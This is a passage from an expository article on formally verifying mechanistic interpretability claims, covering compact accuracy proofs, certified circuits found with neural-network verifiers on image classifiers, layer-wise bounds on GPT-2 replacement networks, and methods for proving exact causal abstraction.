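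Proofs lose so much because they have to assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. For example, the explanation ignores the part of attention that depends on a number's position. When Gross and colleagues deleted that part, average accuracy went from 99.92 to 99.93 percent. This is good experimental evidence that the part doesn't matter, but a proof about the original network still has to allow for the most harmful effect the part could have. When the explanation leaves out several parts, the proof also has to assume that their effects add up, although in practice they may mostly cancel out. Gross and colleagues identify this as a main obstacle to short proofs for larger models.

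The result is also an average, so a bound of 95.31 percent allows up to about 787,000 wrong answers without identifying them. Because it applies to the network's accuracy on ordinary inputs, it doesn't bound IIA.

A failed proof can still be informative. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applies the method to 100 networks that combine two reorderings of five objects into one. There are 120 reorderings, so it is easy to try all 14,400 inputs and get the exact accuracy. A faster proof based on the paper's explanation gave a lower bound on accuracy that was near 100 percent for about half the networks and 0 percent for the rest. The researchers then found specific ways in which many of the networks in the second group departed from the explanation. A proof based on a rival explanation gave no useful bound for any network.

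A bound of 0 percent on a network's accuracy means that the explanation was not good enough to prove a higher one. The network may still be accurate. Proving a bound is a stricter test of an explanation than getting a high average on a sample, which an incomplete explanation can do.

There is also a theorem that bounds IIA directly. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) compares a network with a reduced version of itself in which simpler parts replace some of the originals. After a swap, the network's top answer leads the runner-up by some margin. If no score in the reduced version differs from the original by as much as half that margin, the top answer can't change. So a swap can fail only if the margin is small or the difference in scores is large. For any threshold t,

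failure rate ≤ (share of swaps with a margin of at most 2t) + D/t²

where D is the average of the squared largest difference. If 2 percent of swaps have a margin of at most 2 and D is 0.01, then choosing t = 1 gives a failure rate of at most 3 percent.

The inequality is proved, but the experiments measure D on a sample, so the bound is only as reliable as that sample. To make a claim about every swap, we would have to prove that the difference in scores always stays below half the margin.

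### Certifying a circuit around chosen inputs

A verifier for neural networks can prove such limits for every point in a small region. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use one to find circuits that stay close to the full network throughout a neighbourhood of some chosen images.

They define two kinds of guarantee. A circuit is input-robust if it stays close to the network when the image changes. Everything outside the circuit is fixed, for instance at zero. For every image z within a distance r of the chosen image x, the condition is

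|circuit's output on z − network's output on z| ≤ δ

where δ is the tolerance.

A circuit is patching-robust if it stays close to the network when the values outside the circuit change. The circuit processes x itself, while everything outside it takes the values it has when the network processes z. For every z within the distance r, the condition is

|circuit's output on x, with the rest as on z − network's output on x| ≤ δ

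This resembles an interchange intervention with x as the base and z as the source, except that it copies the values that are supposed not to matter.

#### How the verifier compares two networks

Verifiers normally check a single network, so Hadad and colleagues combine the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network. For input robustness, both parts receive the same image. For patching robustness, the full network receives z and passes the values outside the circuit to the copy, which receives x. The verifier then checks whether any permitted image makes the outputs differ by more than δ.

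In a made-up example, a network takes one number, x, as input. It has two units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with 0. The first unit receives x, and the second receives x − 0.5. The network outputs the first unit's value plus 30 times the second's. The circuit keeps only the first unit. At x = 0.4, the network and the circuit both return 0.4.

If x can vary by 0.1 around 0.4, then x − 0.5 is never positive. The second unit therefore always contributes 0, and we have proved perfect agreement for infinitely many inputs. If x can vary by 0.2, then x − 0.5 can be as large as 0.1, and the second unit can contribute up to 30 × 0.1 = 3. With a tolerance of 2, the circuit fails at x = 0.6, which a test at x = 0.4 alone would have missed.

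The example also shows why the two halves belong in one problem. When x varies by 0.1, each output lies between 0.3 and 0.5. If we knew only those ranges, we could not rule out a difference of up to 0.2, although the outputs are always equal.

Real verifiers track such ranges through many layers. If the result is too imprecise, they divide the problem into smaller cases. Each query ends with a proof, a counterexample, or a timeout after about 45 seconds. To find a circuit, Hadad and colleagues start with the whole network and try removing one component at a time. They leave a component out only if the verifier proves that the remaining circuit still meets the condition.

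#### What the certified circuits cost

They compared this procedure with one that checks the tolerance only on the chosen images themselves, three for each circuit. The networks classify small photographs (CIFAR-10), handwritten digits (MNIST) and traffic signs (GTSRB), or help an aircraft taxi along a runway (TaxiNet). The first table gives the results for input robustness.

| Network | Components | Sampled circuits that hold throughout | Size, sampled | Size, certified | Time, sampled | Time, certified |
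|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 31 | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 48 | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 0.01 s | 180 s |

All the certified circuits held throughout their neighbourhoods because the procedure never accepts a removal without a proof. They needed at most about three more components on average, but three images were too few to identify those components.

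For patching robustness, the comparison was with circuits that researchers had found by setting everything else to zero or to its average value.

| Network | Zero: circuits that hold | Average: circuits that hold | Size, zero | Size, average | Size, certified | Time, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.4% | 33.3% | 65.1 | 64.1 | 65.6 | 5,409 s |
| MNIST | 58.0% | 55.7% | 20.0 | 19.2 | 17.0 | 715 s |
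| GTSRB | 38.0% | 40.5% | 32.6 | 33.4 | 34.3 | 2,907 s |
| TaxiNet | 57.1% | 63.3% | 5.8 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 176 s |

Again, agreement held for every certified circuit. On MNIST, the certified circuits were even smaller than the others. The percentages exclude circuits on which the verifier timed out. For CIFAR-10, that was 31 percent of the circuits, so the true figures could be quite different.

These comparisons understate how well sampling can work. A researcher who tested many altered versions of each image, or used gradients to search for ones that expose failures, would probably reject many of the circuits that failed, but still wouldn't have a proof.

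The main experiments also don't guarantee that the circuit and the network give the same answer. For the three classifiers, the tolerance applies only to the score of the correct class, so another class could overtake it in the circuit. Hadad and colleagues also ran a test on MNIST that covers the correct class's lead over the runner-up, which is closer to what IIA measures. This time 73 percent of the sampled circuits passed. The certified circuits had 12 neurons on average, compared with about five for the sampled ones.

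The neighbourhoods are small, and enlarging them makes the circuits less useful as explanations, because the certified circuits then include nearly the whole network. The MNIST results in the first table are for changes of up to 0.01 per pixel. With changes of up to 0.05, none of the sampled circuits held. The certified ones did, but they contained 28.75 of the 31 neurons on average.

In another experiment, on 50 images of digits, Hadad and colleagues required both kinds of robustness at once. Agreement had to hold when the circuit and the network processed any image within 0.01 of the chosen one and the values outside the circuit came from any image within 0.012. This covers every combination of base and source in those neighbourhoods. But the comparison still doesn't include a high-level algorithm. Certifying a circuit shows which components are enough to reproduce the output, but someone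 still has to work out what they compute.

### Why verification is hard to scale

Each unit in a network like our example is either on or off, and the network behaves differently for each combination of on and off units. The MNIST network has 24 such units in its two hidden layers, so there are up to 16.8 million combinations. Verifiers rule out most of them without checking each one, but in the worst case, the running time of every known method grows exponentially with the number of units. The problem is NP-hard, so an efficient general solution would also solve a large class of other problems for which nobody has found an efficient solution.

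Certification is slow even for small networks. At 2,971 seconds for every three images, certifying circuits for the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10 would take about 115 days on the same equipment. The result would cover only small neighbourhoods of those images.

Researchers are actively developing faster verification tools. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report on eight teams that competed on 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks. Hadad and colleagues took their CIFAR-10 network from an earlier round of this competition and expect their method to improve as verifiers do. For now, both compact proofs and certified circuits are limited to small models because the techniques are difficult to apply to modern transformers, according to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026).

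One way to verify larger models is to take a single layer at a time. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, do this for replacement networks, which stand in for part of a language model and express its activity as a short list of features people can label. They ask how far a replacement can depart from the original when someone rewords the input.

For each layer, they record the internal states that several rewordings produce and build a region that contains them all. A verifier then proves an upper limit on the difference anywhere in that region. They also search the region for states with a large difference, so the true maximum lies between the largest difference they found and the limit they proved. In GPT-2, both figures rise in later layers. If only the limit rose, the cause could just be an imprecise verifier.

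Training a replacement with verification in mind reduced the proved limit by about 90 percent in one layer. Yet only two or three of the 20 most active features were guaranteed to stay among the top 20 after a rewording. Ladner and Althoff attribute this to the language model itself, whose next-word prediction changed in 21 percent of cases when they replaced one word with a synonym. Their explanation is reasonable, but it means a close numerical match doesn't guarantee a stable interpretation.

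The guarantee covers every state in the region, but the region comes from a sample, so another rewording could produce a state outside it. To cover every permitted rewording, the researchers would have to prove that every state in one layer's region produces a state in the next layer's region. Their regions are still too small for this, by a factor of about five in one layer of GPT-2.

Even with regions that fit together, small errors can accumulate. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) therefore has separate axioms for the error of each part of an explanation and for the error of the whole. Suppose each of ten steps adds an error of up to 0.01 and doubles any error it receives. The total can then reach

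0.01 × (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512) = 10.23

which is more than a thousand times the error of a single step. Refinement proofs avoid this because each link in the chain is exact.

### What a universal theorem would have to cover

For interchange interventions, the counterpart of a refinement proof would be a proof of exact abstraction. It would have to cover every base input in the domain, every choice of high-level variables to replace, and every choice of a source input in the domain to supply each variable's new value.

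*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) gives a general definition of such agreement, with a condition for every collection of non-overlapping sets of high-level variables. If there are N inputs and k variables, each variable either keeps its own value or takes one from any of N sources. The number of cases is therefore

N × (N + 1)^k

For the hand-built network with 81 inputs and two variables, the total is 81 × 82² = 544,644 runs. Of these, 81 are ordinary runs, 13,122 swap one variable and 531,441 swap both.

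To prove exact abstraction for a language model, a researcher would first have to define the domain. A high-level model that completes a sentence with the right name makes no prediction about a recipe, so the theorem would need a precondition specifying which texts it covers. The researcher would also have to fix the alignment and decide what counts as the same output. The proof would also have to match the arithmetic of the computer that runs the network. Somani's proof uses exact fractions, while real hardware rounds its results.

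A proof wouldn't necessarily have to examine each case separately. Take the network that adds three numbers from 0 to 9. Suppose we can find a region of possible activity at the aligned location for each partial sum from 0 to 18. Suppose we can also find a region for each third number from 0 to 9 in everything else at the same depth. It would then be enough to prove two statements:

- Every input produces activity in the regions for its own partial sum and its own third number.
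- For every partial sum v and third number w, any combination of activity from the two regions makes the network return v + w.

The two statements cover all million pairs, because every swap combines activity from one region of each kind. The second statement has 19 × 10 = 190 cases, and a verifier could try to prove each one for a whole region at once. The number of cases to prove doesn't depend on the number of inputs, as with the counter that stores its tens separately.

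The first statement is about what the network stores, which IIA doesn't test directly. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* likewise criticizes IIA for failing to evaluate whether internal representations are equivalent.

Both statements would be hard to prove for a language model. The first would have to hold for every text in the domain. The regions might then be so large that some combinations of activity in them give a wrong answer, even if no pair of texts produces those combinations. In that case the second statement would be false, and the proof would fail even though every real swap succeeds.

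None of the results we have discussed establishes exact abstraction for an ordinary language model. Hadad and colleagues cover combinations of base and source, but only near chosen images and without a high-level algorithm. Somani has a high-level program but compares it with the circuit on ordinary prompts, not on swaps. Ladner and Althoff work with ordinary language models, but they compare one layer at a time with a replacement network.

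### Ruling out every other candidate

Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, start with a list of candidate explanations and run an intervention for which some of them predict different results. They discard the candidates whose predictions were wrong and repeat until no permitted intervention could separate those that remain. If the true explanation was on the list, every remaining candidate agrees with it on every permitted intervention, including the ones they didn't run.

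In the adding network, the partial sum and the third number are both 3 on the input (1, 2, 3), so a location that stores a 3 could hold either. Suppose we replace the activity there with its value on (4, 5, 6). The network should return 9 + 3 = 12 if the location holds the partial sum, and 1 + 2 + 6 = 9 if it holds the third number. If it returns 12 and there are no other candidates, we know the result of every other swap at that location without running it.

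But this conclusion depends on which candidates are on the list. A network that stores the partial sum and makes a mistake only when the source is (9, 9, 9) would also return 12. If the list left out that network, the procedure would wrongly guarantee agreement. With programs, the proof would expose such a fault, as it did for the counter with the stray line.

Khanzadeh and colleagues tested the procedure on networks that read coloured digits. In the training images, the colour always matched the size of the digit, so a network could get every answer right by reading either the shape or the colour. The procedure needed an average of 13.6 interventions per image to guarantee what a network would do under every permitted intervention. They then ran all the permitted interventions, and the guarantees held whenever the true explanation was on the list.

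Another experiment used networks that bypassed an internal unit on which all the candidates relied. The list of candidates therefore lacked the true explanation, and the procedure could issue a false guarantee without warning. Twenty additional interventions, chosen at random, exposed as false 69 percent of the guarantees that covered that unit. For the other 31 percent, all twenty interventions agreed with the guarantee. A random check is still worth running after a proof, because it can reveal that one of the proof's assumptions is false.
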